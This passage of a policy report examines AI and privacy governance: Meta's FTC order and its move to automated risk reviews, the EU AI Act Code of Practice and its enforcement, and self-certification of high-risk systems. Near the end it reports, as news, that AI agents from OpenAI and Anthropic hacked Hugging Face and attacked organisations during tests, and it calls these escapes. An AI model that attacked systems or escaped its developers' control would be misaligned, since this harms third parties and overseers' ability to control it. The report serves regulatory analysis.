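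Meta's own figures also measure effort more than results. In January 2025 the company said it had spent more than $8 billion on the privacy programme since 2019. It reported that more than 3,000 people worked mainly on privacy at the end of 2023, up from a few hundred in 2019. It has also reported an average of about 1,200 reviews a month, or roughly 40 a day including weekends, and a large share of these presumably concern small changes. In 2023, The Dallas Express reported, Meta claimed that the outside assessment then under way had already taken more than 200,000 audit hours, or about 100 people working full time for a year.

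### The gaps and the fight over fixing them

The first assessment under the new order covered the six months to April 2021. EPIC, a privacy campaign group, says the assessor was Protiviti, a consulting firm. According to the FTC, the assessor found so many gaps and weaknesses, some serious, that together they created substantial risks to the public. The FTC blacked out the number of gaps in the public documents, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2023) noted that the public version does not make clear what the gaps were.

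In May 2023 the FTC moved to tighten the order. It alleged that Meta had failed to set up an effective privacy programme, had misled users about apps that could still receive their data after they had stopped using them, and had let children on Messenger Kids talk to people their parents had not approved. According to the FTC's *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority* (2025), the proposed order would have stopped Meta from releasing any new or changed product until the assessor confirmed in writing that the programme fully complied and had no material gaps. It would also have barred Meta from making money from the data of users under 18.

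A halt on launches would have given the review a force it had lacked, because a flaw in the compliance function would have immediately held up the product teams' work. It would also have given an outside assessor extraordinary power, and a law firm objected on LexBlog that the assessor would become the "master of all new launches". Few assessors would want to certify that a programme of this size had no material gaps, and a company that pays its assessor might look for one willing to do so.

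Meta's head of communications called the action a "political stunt", as JD Supra (2023) reported, and the company later said the allegations were without merit. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, objected that the FTC was relying on an assessment from 2021 when a newer one was about to appear. The objection is fair because the programme was only months old when the assessor examined it, although the problems may have lasted longer. Bedoya (2023), a commissioner who voted for the action, questioned in *Statement of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya* whether the ban on using minors' data was closely enough connected to the original order and the alleged breaches.

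The dispute soon turned to who may change the order. The 2019 settlement consisted of a court order that imposed the fine and an attached list of privacy duties, which the FTC then issued as its own order. Meta argued that the duties were part of the court's order and that the agency could not change them by itself. A district judge disagreed in November 2023. In January 2025 the FTC ruled that it had the power to modify consent orders, but left the question of the court's role to the appeals court.

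That court reversed the district judge in May 2025. Judge Randolph (2025), in *United States v. Facebook, Inc*, held that the privacy duties were part of the district court's order, so the district court had authority over them. He sent the case back without deciding whether the FTC could change them. The FTC put its own proceeding on hold in July. The government still defends the agency's power, and in April 2026 it asked the district court to reject a renewed motion by Meta, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026). Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* that Meta's lawyer returned to the district court on 12 November 2026 to argue that only that court has jurisdiction.

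The 2020 order still applies. The FTC proposed to strengthen it more than three years ago, but neither the agency nor a court has decided whether the alleged gaps justified doing so. A regulator that expects to revise an order as technology changes should probably state in the settlement who may revise it and how.

In August 2026 a federal judge approved a settlement between Meta and 29 states over harm to children and teenagers. Meta will pay about $12.2 billion over ten years. Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States Over Alleged Harms to Children* (2026) reports that Meta and a committee of the states will jointly choose an independent auditor, who will publish summaries of its reports. The auditor will also be able to communicate directly with the attorneys general, according to National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation* (2026).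 Under the FTC's order, Meta selects the assessor, subject to approval by the privacy committee and the agency, and the assessments go to the FTC. The summaries published under the states' settlement should make it easier for outsiders to tell whether a gap found in one report remains in the next.

### Handing the review to software

In May 2025 NPR reported, in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks*, that Meta intended to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. According to internal documents NPR saw, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an instant decision listing the risks and the requirements to meet before launch. The team would then confirm that it had met the requirements. Humans would no longer review projects by default, but would still review some, such as those with new risks. According to the documents, Meta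 was also considering automating reviews in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and auditing them, and that people would still assess new or complex issues. In October 2025 the New York Times reported that the company had laid off more than 100 people who worked on risk review. Michel Protti, the executive in charge of product compliance, told staff that replacing bespoke manual reviews with a more consistent, automated process had produced more accurate and reliable results.

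There is a reasonable case for this. At 1,200 reviews a month, many must concern changes that resemble hundreds of earlier ones, and software can apply the same rule to them consistently. Reviewers with fewer routine cases could spend longer on the caption feature. The main danger is that cases will be sorted wrongly. The people who fill in the questionnaire want to launch the product and are rarely privacy experts, so they may describe something new as a small change without meaning to deceive anyone. If the software then wrongly classes the case as routine, it may never reach the people who could have spotted the mistake. In the three lines model, this means the product team takes over part of the job of the people meant to check it.

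The order does not clearly prohibit any of this. It requires Meta to conduct a privacy review before launch but does not say that a person must carry it out. The drafters evidently thought about the difference between people and software, because the clause on monitoring outside developers calls for both "ongoing manual reviews and automated scans". The clause on product review has no such wording, perhaps because the drafters assumed in 2019 that people would do the review.

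A future order could close the gap by requiring a qualified person to approve every product with a material risk, giving that person the power to delay a launch, and having the assessor re-examine a random sample of the cases that software had passed. It could also set a minimum number of reviewers, though a fixed number would become outdated over 20 years. Rules on dismissal matter because they make objections less risky for the person who raises them, although no order can supply good judgement or make a reviewer willing to challenge a senior engineer. The 2020 order's dismissal rules protect the designated compliance officers, but not the reviewers who work under them.

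The order provides one check on the switch to automation. If Meta changes a safeguard partway through an assessment period, the assessor has to evaluate the new version separately. The assessor should therefore have tested whether the automated system catches what human reviewers used to catch. But the assessments go to the FTC, and the 2023 documents suggest that the public may see little of them.

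### Do privacy officers have real influence?

*Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011), by the Berkeley scholars Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, reports encouraging findings from interviews with nine chief privacy officers whom others in the field had identified as leaders. These officers had access to senior management and helped shape company strategy, and many had placed privacy staff inside the business units. They described their job as working out what customers would expect, which went well beyond following the letter of the law. In their book *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), Bamberger and Mulligan extended the interviews to Germany, France, Spain and the United Kingdom, and found the most influential officers in Germany and the United States.

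Ari Waldman, a legal scholar, studied people further down the organisation. For *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), he interviewed engineers and other technologists, as well as lawyers who drafted privacy notices, and studied how products were designed. He found that privacy barely figured in much of that work, and that the people who built the products tended to understand it narrowly, as giving notice or keeping data secure. In *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), he used Edelman's theory to argue that assessments, policies and paper trails had become substitutes for actual protection. His book *Industry Unbound* (2021) drew on interviews with scores of people in the industry and on internal company documents.

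These findings are easier to reconcile than the scholars' conclusions. A privacy officer may influence the chief executive while an engineer four levels below has never met anyone from the privacy team. Bamberger and Mulligan chose to interview respected officers, who probably had more influence than most and had some reason to overstate it. Waldman's interviews are closer to design work, but they are not a random sample either, and an engineer may be unaware of a decision that a privacy officer made before the project reached the engineer. Neither method measures whether users' data was safer as a result, and there is no equivalent of the workforce figures that let researchers test equal-opportunity measures.

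Waldman disagrees more sharply with Bamberger and Mulligan about vague law. He shares Edelman's view that vague law invites symbolic compliance. Bamberger and Mulligan found that it could strengthen the privacy officer's position. Nobody could be sure what the FTC would next call unfair, so executives needed someone who could anticipate it, which a checklist could not do. They worried that detailed procedural rules would make the officer's job clerical again.

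Meta's experience gives some support to both views. Under the vague 2012 order, the company's own description of its controls became the standard for judging them, much as Waldman would expect. The 2020 order replaced that with detailed questions and written records, which make it harder to skip a review or hide the reasons for a decision. But a review of standard questions is easier to turn into a questionnaire and then automate, which is close to what Bamberger and Mulligan feared. It probably works best to have detailed rules for records and reporting lines, and to leave a named person free to decide the cases that don't fit the form.

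## The EU code for the most capable models: duties of risk governance

Unlike the FTC's 2020 order, which binds only Meta, the European Union's rules for the most capable AI models cover every developer that sells such a model in the EU, and the developers helped to draft the details. The rules come from the AI Act of 2024, which puts extra duties on developers of "general-purpose" models with "systemic risk". A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, and other firms can build it into their products. Systemic risk is the risk of large-scale harm from the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

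### Four duties and a voluntary way to meet them

Article 55 of the Act gives the provider, the company that puts the model on the market, four duties:

- test the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests in which people try to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models
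- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and attack

The article does not mention a board, a risk officer or an auditor, so a company could leave all four duties to its safety researchers. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how a company should organise the work. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all general-purpose models, while its Safety and Security chapter applies only to those with systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces that chapter with a statement by its chairs, independent experts whom the Commission appointed. The chairs assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the chapter, and warned that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years.

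Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but they must comply with Article 55 either way. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a provider may show compliance by other methods if it convinces the Commission that they are adequate. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission suggests that such a provider compare its measures with the Code's and explain the gaps, and warns non-signatories to expect more requests for information. The Commission is therefore likely to use the Code to assess even companies that reject it.

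Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code, as Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The 3% figure is higher for any company with turnover above €500 million. The Commission can fine companies for breaching the Act, not the Code, but it must take their commitments under the Code into account when it sets the amount.

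### From the framework to the model report

A signatory first writes a safety framework that defines tiers of risk, mainly by what a model can do, and describes the safeguards needed at each tier. The framework also forecasts when the company's models will reach the next tier and states who is responsible for what. The company must confirm the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model and at least two weeks before release. It must then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. At least once a year after release, the company must check whether the framework is still adequate and whether staff have followed it, and list any lapses and the reasons for them.

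Before release, the company carries out a full risk assessment. The assessment always includes four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the company writes scenarios, tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Suppose tests show that a model can guide a novice through several steps of making a pathogen, and that the framework calls for filters on the model's answers at that level. The company must allow a safety margin, because its testers may not have found everything the model can do and users may find a way around the filters. If the risk is still too high, the company must hold the model back, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. Independent outside testers must normally assess the model as well,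 unless it is similar to one that the company has already shown to be safe enough or the company cannot find a qualified tester.

The company decides what level of risk is acceptable, although it has to justify its criteria. The chapter is also weaker on internal deployment than on public release. A company may use a model only if the risk is acceptable, but it does not have to complete the full assessment until it puts the model on the market. Before then, it has to run only lighter tests at points it has chosen, and to do more if the results warrant it. Staff could work with a powerful new model for months on the basis of those lighter tests.

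By the day of release, the company must send the AI Office a model report. The report explains why the risk is acceptable, what would make that judgement wrong, and how the company decided to go ahead. It includes outside testers' reports and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can see what the model did as well as its scores. It also describes how the company has used the model internally. The company can send the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends a shorter version first and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. For its most capable models, the company must generally update the report every six months.

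Officials therefore see much more than the public, for whom the company has to publish summaries only "as necessary".

### Who answers for the risk

Commitment 8 of the Code requires the company to define responsibility for systemic risk at every level: the board or another independent body, the top executives, the operating teams and, where they exist, internal and external auditors. It divides the work into four responsibilities and describes one arrangement that counts as sufficient. In a large company, it looks like this:

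| Responsibility | The work | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Oversees how the company assesses and reduces risk | A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or another independent body |
| Ownership | Manages the risks and the response to serious incidents | The executives who run research or products, and the managers under them |
| Support and monitoring | Helps and checks the risk owners, and conducts risk assessments | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products |
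| Assurance | Tells the board whether the risk management is adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with an audit team or equivalent and outside help as appropriate |

This is the three lines model with a board committee above it. The monitoring executive may not also run research or products, and this requirement is the most likely to cause difficulty. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic put Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, in charge of overseeing its safety policy. If a chief science officer is responsible for the research that creates the risk, the company would need to give the monitoring role to somebody else or show that it meets Commitment 8 in another way.

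A company may try a different arrangement, because the one in the table is a safe harbour, not a minimum. Internal audit is probably the easiest part to leave out, because the Code's general list of levels includes internal auditors only "if available" and a company can argue that another body does an equivalent job. Smaller companies have a lighter version, in which one board member can handle the oversight and the board itself periodically reviews the company's risk management.

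The company's management bodies must also ensure that the people with these responsibilities have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power matters because testers often need the same chips as the teams training the next model. The Code sets no minimum for any of these resources, so the AI Office would have to judge each case by the size of the risk.

The last part of Commitment 8 is a "healthy risk culture". Signs of one include staff who say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns, reporting channels that people use, pay that does not reward excessive risk-taking, and no retaliation against staff who inform the authorities. The third draft of the Code made non-retaliation a separate commitment, but the final version lists it only as an example. EU whistleblower law still protects some staff who inform the authorities.

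Commitment 8 specifies little about the powers of the roles it creates, compared with Meta's 2020 order. It does not set how often the auditor must report to the board or restrict who may dismiss the risk executive, and it gives neither of them a veto over a release. More than a year after publication, the commitment was still unclear enough to need a legal study. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) focuses on how responsibilities are defined, which it finds most in need of clarification, and gives companies a detailed checklist. The checklist gives companies a better idea of what to set up, but it also makes symbolic compliance easier.

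### What an internal audit would cost

Few AI developers have described an internal audit of their risk management, so most would have to design one from scratch. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, set out the main choices: what the auditors examine, who employs them, how often they audit, and what they may see. They compare the possible scopes as follows:

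| Scope | A question the auditors might ask | How fast the findings go out of date | Cost to the company | Disruption to releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Do the tests reveal what the model can really do? | Fast | High | High |
| Systems | Would the logs and access controls catch misuse? | Moderately | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Who can override a decision to delay a release? | Slowly | Low | Low |
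| All three | Did the board know about the weaknesses that the tests found? | Slowly | High | Medium |

The ratings are judgements rather than measured costs, but the reasons behind them are sensible. Auditing a model takes scarce specialists and can delay its release, and the result loses value as users find new ways around the safeguards. The audit also doesn't show whether someone could steal the model. A governance audit needs mostly ordinary skills, such as checking whether the safety committee met before the release, what evidence it had, and whether anyone overruled it.

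Outside groups such as METR and Apollo Research already test models for several developers, but Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone independently checks the companies' wider governance. A new audit team would therefore probably be most useful if it started with governance and systems.

In-house auditors know the company and keep sensitive material inside it, but they depend on it for their pay and careers. An outside firm is more independent, but using one means more people see that material. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixture in which an internal chief audit executive brings in outside specialists and gives each only the access the job requires.

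An annual audit is the least disruptive, but major models appear roughly every 110 days, so each audit would cover about three releases. Quarterly or continuous audits keep up better but take more time from the developers and safety staff auditors must question. Since governance changes more slowly than models, a company could audit governance once a year and check its technical safeguards more often.

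Access involves a similar trade-off between good evidence and security. Policies and organisation charts are safe to share but show only what is supposed to happen. Interviews and incident records reveal more about what happens in practice. The strongest evidence is in logs, test results and code, which a thief or a competitor would also want. Gomez and colleagues suggest tiers of access, time limits, or a secure "clean room" for the most sensitive material.

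### Reporting serious incidents

The Safety and Security chapter sets deadlines for a first report to the AI Office:

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying itself out of the company | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

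The company must then update the report at least every four weeks and submit a final version, with an analysis of the causes, within 60 days of resolving the incident. It must keep the records for at least five years.

The deadlines start when the company learns that its model was involved in an incident, so poor monitoring can delay them or prevent them from ever starting. To limit this, the Code requires companies to follow press and police reports and to make it easy for users and other firms to report incidents.

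### What the Code took from the companies

Several developers had built parts of this before any law required it. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. At a summit in Seoul that month, 16 companies promised to publish similar policies, and a few more joined later. They agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds, and to assign roles, responsibilities and resources inside the company. Twelve companies had published a framework when Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed them in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, while six others that had promised one, including Mistral,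 had not. By signing the Code, Mistral took on a duty to write one for the AI Office.

The Code's drafters adopted the companies' basic design of capability tiers, matching safeguards and a decision not to proceed if the safeguards fall short. The companies influenced the drafting openly and continuously. The European Commission invited comments on its *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) through a survey, working groups and workshops for providers. Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, matched that draft's safety measures with passages from the companies' documents, so negotiators could see which proposals had a precedent.

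This is legal endogeneity in Edelman's sense, but the drafters also went beyond the companies' own commitments. Most companies had written that they "may" take important steps such as pausing development, but under the Code they "will only proceed" if the risk is acceptable. OpenAI and Anthropic had reserved the right to judge their safeguards partly by what competitors did, and the Code's test of acceptable risk has no such clause. None of the twelve frameworks included a commitment not to interfere with the findings of outside evaluators, but under the Code a company may not retaliate against researchers who follow its rules on disclosure, and can normally delay their publications by no more than 30 business days.

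Commitment 8 draws less on AI companies' own practices. Its board committees, risk officers and auditors reflect practice in other safety-critical industries, according to the Commission's study of the commitment. Most developers had not yet adopted this model when the drafters included it.

Outside testing was among the most disputed parts of the drafts. Google criticised it publicly in early 2025, but the final text kept the requirement, with the exceptions described above. Protection from retaliation was also disputed, and the final text dropped the separate commitment to it.

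Company practice will continue to influence what the Code requires, because the Code calls for "state-of-the-art" frameworks and tests, and the leading companies largely determine that standard. If one of them develops a better test, the AI Office can expect the others to match it. But if they all cut back together, the Office will find it harder to show that any one has fallen short. Formal European standards may eventually replace the Code as the usual way to comply. MLex's *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* reports that leading developers want industry to lead the writing of safety standards.

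### How the published frameworks score

The evaluation by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI shows how far the companies' public promises were from this kind of governance. They scored each of the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, taken largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework got 0% on a criterion it did not mention and 100% on one it met to the highest possible standard. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the work.

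| Company | Overall | Risk governance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 20% |

SaferAI had helped G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, to write its framework, so its third place deserves some caution.

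A company that copied the best provision on each criterion from its competitors would have scored 54% overall and 75% on governance. The gap between this hypothetical score and the median was wider for governance than for any other group of criteria. Companies could narrow that gap now, because they can appoint a risk officer or an auditor without waiting for better ways to test models. Yet only Anthropic described a dedicated risk executive in detail. Eight of the twelve companies scored zero on that criterion, and seven scored zero on internal audit.

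The scores measure what companies wrote, and their practices may be better or worse. Google DeepMind may have stronger internal controls than its 12% governance score suggests. xAI, by contrast, released Grok 4 without publishing the test results it had promised in its framework. A low score also does not prove a breach of the Code, because the scoring criteria only partly overlap with the Code and the AI Office may receive more information than a company publishes.

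Companies can also weaken their frameworks. A draft of xAI's contained specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the final version of August 2025 left them out. By then Grok 4 had exceeded the draft's threshold for cyberattacks. Stelling and colleagues found that companies had sometimes diluted their commitments without a clear justification. The Code now requires companies to record how and why they changed a framework, so the AI Office can at least question the changes.

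Some of the frameworks have changed since the evaluation. Anthropic's score is based on its May 2025 policy, but the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 and a third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. OpenAI now also has a framework written to satisfy California law. The table is therefore a baseline from the Code's first months and cannot show whether the Code has improved anything.

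### The AI Office since August 2026

The duties in Article 55 took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. In the meantime, the AI Office held private "technical compliance dialogues" with providers, which the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes as its "first tool of choice". Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to demand documents and access to a model, order safeguards, impose fines, and have a model restricted or withdrawn from the market.

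The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported that they went to more than 30 companies. The requests seem to have come in two sets. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the 30 or so companies had failed to publish summaries of their training data, and that developers of the most advanced models received a separate set on safety. The safety questions covered protection against model theft and the access given to outside evaluators, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts with AI Lab Security Requests*. Published descriptions of the requests do not mention board committees or internal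 audit.

By then the AI Office had a more urgent problem. In July OpenAI had disclosed that its models had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, and Anthropic had disclosed that Claude models had attacked three organisations. Both companies had briefed the Commission by the end of that month, The Financial Express reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In November Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, told journalists that the AI Office had sent both companies further questions. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that the companies had reported incidents but that Brussels still had no overall picture. She said it had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies were sometimes unaware of what their agents were doing. A reporting deadline that starts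 when a company learns of an incident is of little use in such cases.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the new questions cover how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies have since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The answers about these changes could give officials their first good look at whether the internal functions work. Uuk also describes an open letter in which civil society groups complain that the most demanding duties rest on the companies' own declarations and urge the EU to build the capacity to verify them.

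That capacity is still small. In 2026, before its enforcement powers took effect, the AI Office had about 140 staff, 40 of whom worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The chairs of the Safety and Security chapter had called for 100 people in the safety unit and 200 to implement the Act as a whole. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* mentions additional support from a panel of 60 independent experts, a lead scientific adviser and a tool for whistleblowers, which the chairs had also recommended.

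In early December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. It has not announced a fine under Article 55.

Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test, as Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, and a case would have to settle the question. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The companies could argue that the attacks took place during such work and that a voluntary code cannot extend the law. But Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment. The signatories also accepted in the Code that they should assess risk throughout a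 model's life, including during development, and the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Commission's position would be stronger for any model already on sale at the time. If the exemption applies, the Commission could not fine a signatory for ignoring what the Code says about development and internal use before release.

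## The EU rules for high-risk systems: a quality management system and self-certification

The AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems depend on what a system is for, unlike the duties in Article 55, which are based on a model's capabilities. Some high-risk systems serve the sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring, education and policing. The others protect people's safety in products such as lifts and medical devices, for which product law already requires an outside check. A company that develops a general model normally takes on the high-risk duties only if it sells a system for one of these purposes, but its customers may build such systems on its model.

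Lawmakers borrowed the approach from product safety. The European Ombudsman explains that since 1985, EU product laws have set only "essential requirements" and left the technical details to European standards. A toy manufacturer, for example, can often test its own toy, sign a declaration that it is safe and attach the CE mark. A conformity assessment is the procedure by which a company shows, before sale, that its product meets the legal requirements. The AI Act applies the same procedure to software that sorts people, where the harm may be an unfair rejection rather than a physical injury.

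### What the provider has to write down

Article 17 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a quality management system, a set of written policies, procedures and instructions that ensures compliance with the Act. The article lists 13 elements, which fall into six groups:

| Subject | What the provider must cover |
|---|---|
| Compliance | A strategy for passing the conformity assessment and managing later changes to the system |
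| Design and testing | Methods of design and quality control, the tests and their frequency, and the technical standards the provider will apply |
| Data | How the provider collects, labels, filters, stores and keeps data |
| Risk | The risk management system, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents |
| Records and contacts | Record-keeping, and communication with authorities, customers and others |
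| People and resources | Resource management, and an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of managers and staff |

Article 17 is management-based regulation, since the law lists the subjects that a firm's procedures must cover and the firm writes the procedures. Like Article 55, it does not require independent oversight inside the firm, so a provider could make its head of product responsible for every subject on the list.

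Article 9 sets out the risk management system, a cycle that runs for as long as the AI system is in use. The provider identifies foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and takes measures to reduce them. It tests the AI system against metrics and thresholds it set in advance. After the sale, it collects data on how the AI system performs and uses them to look for risks it missed. The technical file describes the AI system and its tests and contains the plan for this monitoring.

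The cycle covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". Article 9 does not specify who makes that judgement or how much risk is acceptable, so in practice the provider decides first.

### A tool that ranks job applicants

Suppose a company with 60 employees sells software that scores job applicants from their CVs and shows recruiters a ranked list. The European Commission's *Employment* guidance classes such a tool as high-risk even if recruiters can override the ranking, because the scores are a primary input to their decision. Software that only schedules interviews or checks a lawyer's bar membership can qualify for an exemption. A provider that relies on an exemption must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my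 use case a high-risk AI system* (2026). The exemptions do not apply to systems that profile people, so the ranking tool cannot qualify.

The company first identifies the risks. For example, a model trained on past hiring decisions may have learned to mark down women who took career breaks. The company could remove employment dates from the data and decide in advance how large a difference between men's and women's shortlisting rates it will accept. It then tests the tool on applications not used in training. If the difference is too large, it changes the model and tests again. To check for ethnic bias, it may need data on ethnicity. The Act allows it to use such data only if other data will not do, and it must delete the data afterwards.

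The results go into the technical file. Annex IV of the Act requires the file to give, among many other things, the tool's intended purpose, its version and how it interacts with other software. If the tool runs on another company's general-purpose model, the two companies must agree in writing what information and technical access the supplier will provide. A 2026 amendment introduced fines for breaching this duty. A model developer that never sells a hiring tool may therefore still need staff who can answer detailed questions from companies that do.

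The company can now assess its own conformity. Annex VI gives it three things to check:

- that its quality management system complies with Article 17
- that the technical file shows the tool meeting the Act's requirements
- that the design process and the monitoring after sale match the file

No outside body takes part. The company then draws up and signs a declaration that the tool complies with the Act. Under Annex V, the declaration must state that the provider issues it under its "sole responsibility" and give the signatory's name and position. The Act does not say how senior the signatory must be, so a product manager could sign, whereas Meta's 2020 order puts the chief executive's name on the certificate. Under Article 47, the company, not the signatory, assumes responsibility for compliance, and it must keep the declaration for ten years.

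The company registers the tool, adds the CE mark and starts selling. If its monitoring later shows that the tool unfairly rejects older applicants, it must revisit its risk analysis. It may also have to report the problem as a serious incident, because the Act's definition includes breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A substantial change to the tool requires a new conformity assessment.

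The maximum fine for most breaches is the same as under Article 55, except that a small or medium-sized company faces the lower of the fixed sum and the share of turnover, not the higher. This company has a turnover of €12 million, so it would face a fine of at most €360,000, or 3% of turnover.

### Which systems need an outside check

Article 43 prescribes self-assessment for every use in Annex III except biometrics. According to the Act's preamble, lawmakers limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase" because existing certifiers know product safety, but the risks here are of a different kind. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other uses. Before doing so, it must consider how well self-assessment has worked and whether there are enough notified bodies, the testing and certification organisations that member states designate for this work.

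| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit scoring and the other non-biometric uses in Annex III | The provider |
| Biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied the relevant standards and chooses this route; otherwise a notified body |
| The same biometric systems for police, immigration or asylum authorities | As above, but a public supervisory authority takes the place of the notified body |
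| AI in medical devices, lifts and similar products | Whoever the product's own law prescribes, often a notified body |

A notified body examines both the quality management system and the technical file, and Annex VII provides for continued surveillance after approval. The 2026 amendment was mainly meant to simplify the Act, but it strengthened this part by requiring the assessment to include the quality management system when AI is part of a medical device or a similar product. Manufacturers can still avoid a notified body where the product's own law allows it, if they have applied standards covering all the requirements.

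Outside assessment can also fail. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with industrial silicone for years while a notified body, TÜV Rheinland, certified its quality system. The company hid the evidence before announced visits. An auditor who mainly checks procedures can miss what goes into the product, and a hiring tool with flawless documentation could likewise rank people unfairly. But a company that assesses itself has no auditor's visit to prepare for, so finding problems depends on complaints, the company's own monitoring and national authorities that may never review its documentation.

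### Who writes the standards

A provider that wants more certainty can follow a harmonised standard, which a European standards organisation writes at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal lists the standard, a system that follows it has a presumption of conformity, but only with the requirements that the standard covers (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 40 Harmonised Standards and Standardisation Deliverables*). The provider then no longer has to justify its choice of method from scratch, although an authority can still show that the system breaks the law. Standards are voluntary, but a provider that does not use them must explain in its quality management system how it will comply.

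Joint Technical Committee 21 of CEN and CENELEC drafts the standards. CEN and CENELEC are European standards organisations whose members are national standards bodies. Those bodies send experts from companies, consultancies, universities, public agencies and campaign groups, and later vote on the text. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, reported in 2025 that more than half of the committee's members came from companies or consultancies. Several EU officials attend meetings but do not draft, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission reviews each finished standard before deciding whether to submit it for listing.

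EN 18286, the quality management standard, is the first to emerge. The committee released a draft in October 2025, the formal vote closed in June 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced publication on 30 July. CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* describes the draft as turning Article 17 into controls that a company can implement and audit. The standard creates a presumption of conformity only once it is listed in the Official Journal. Lumenova AI (2025), which sells AI governance software, noted in an updated post that this had not yet happened. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* says the standard came into force on 14 October 2026, which may not be the date of a listing.

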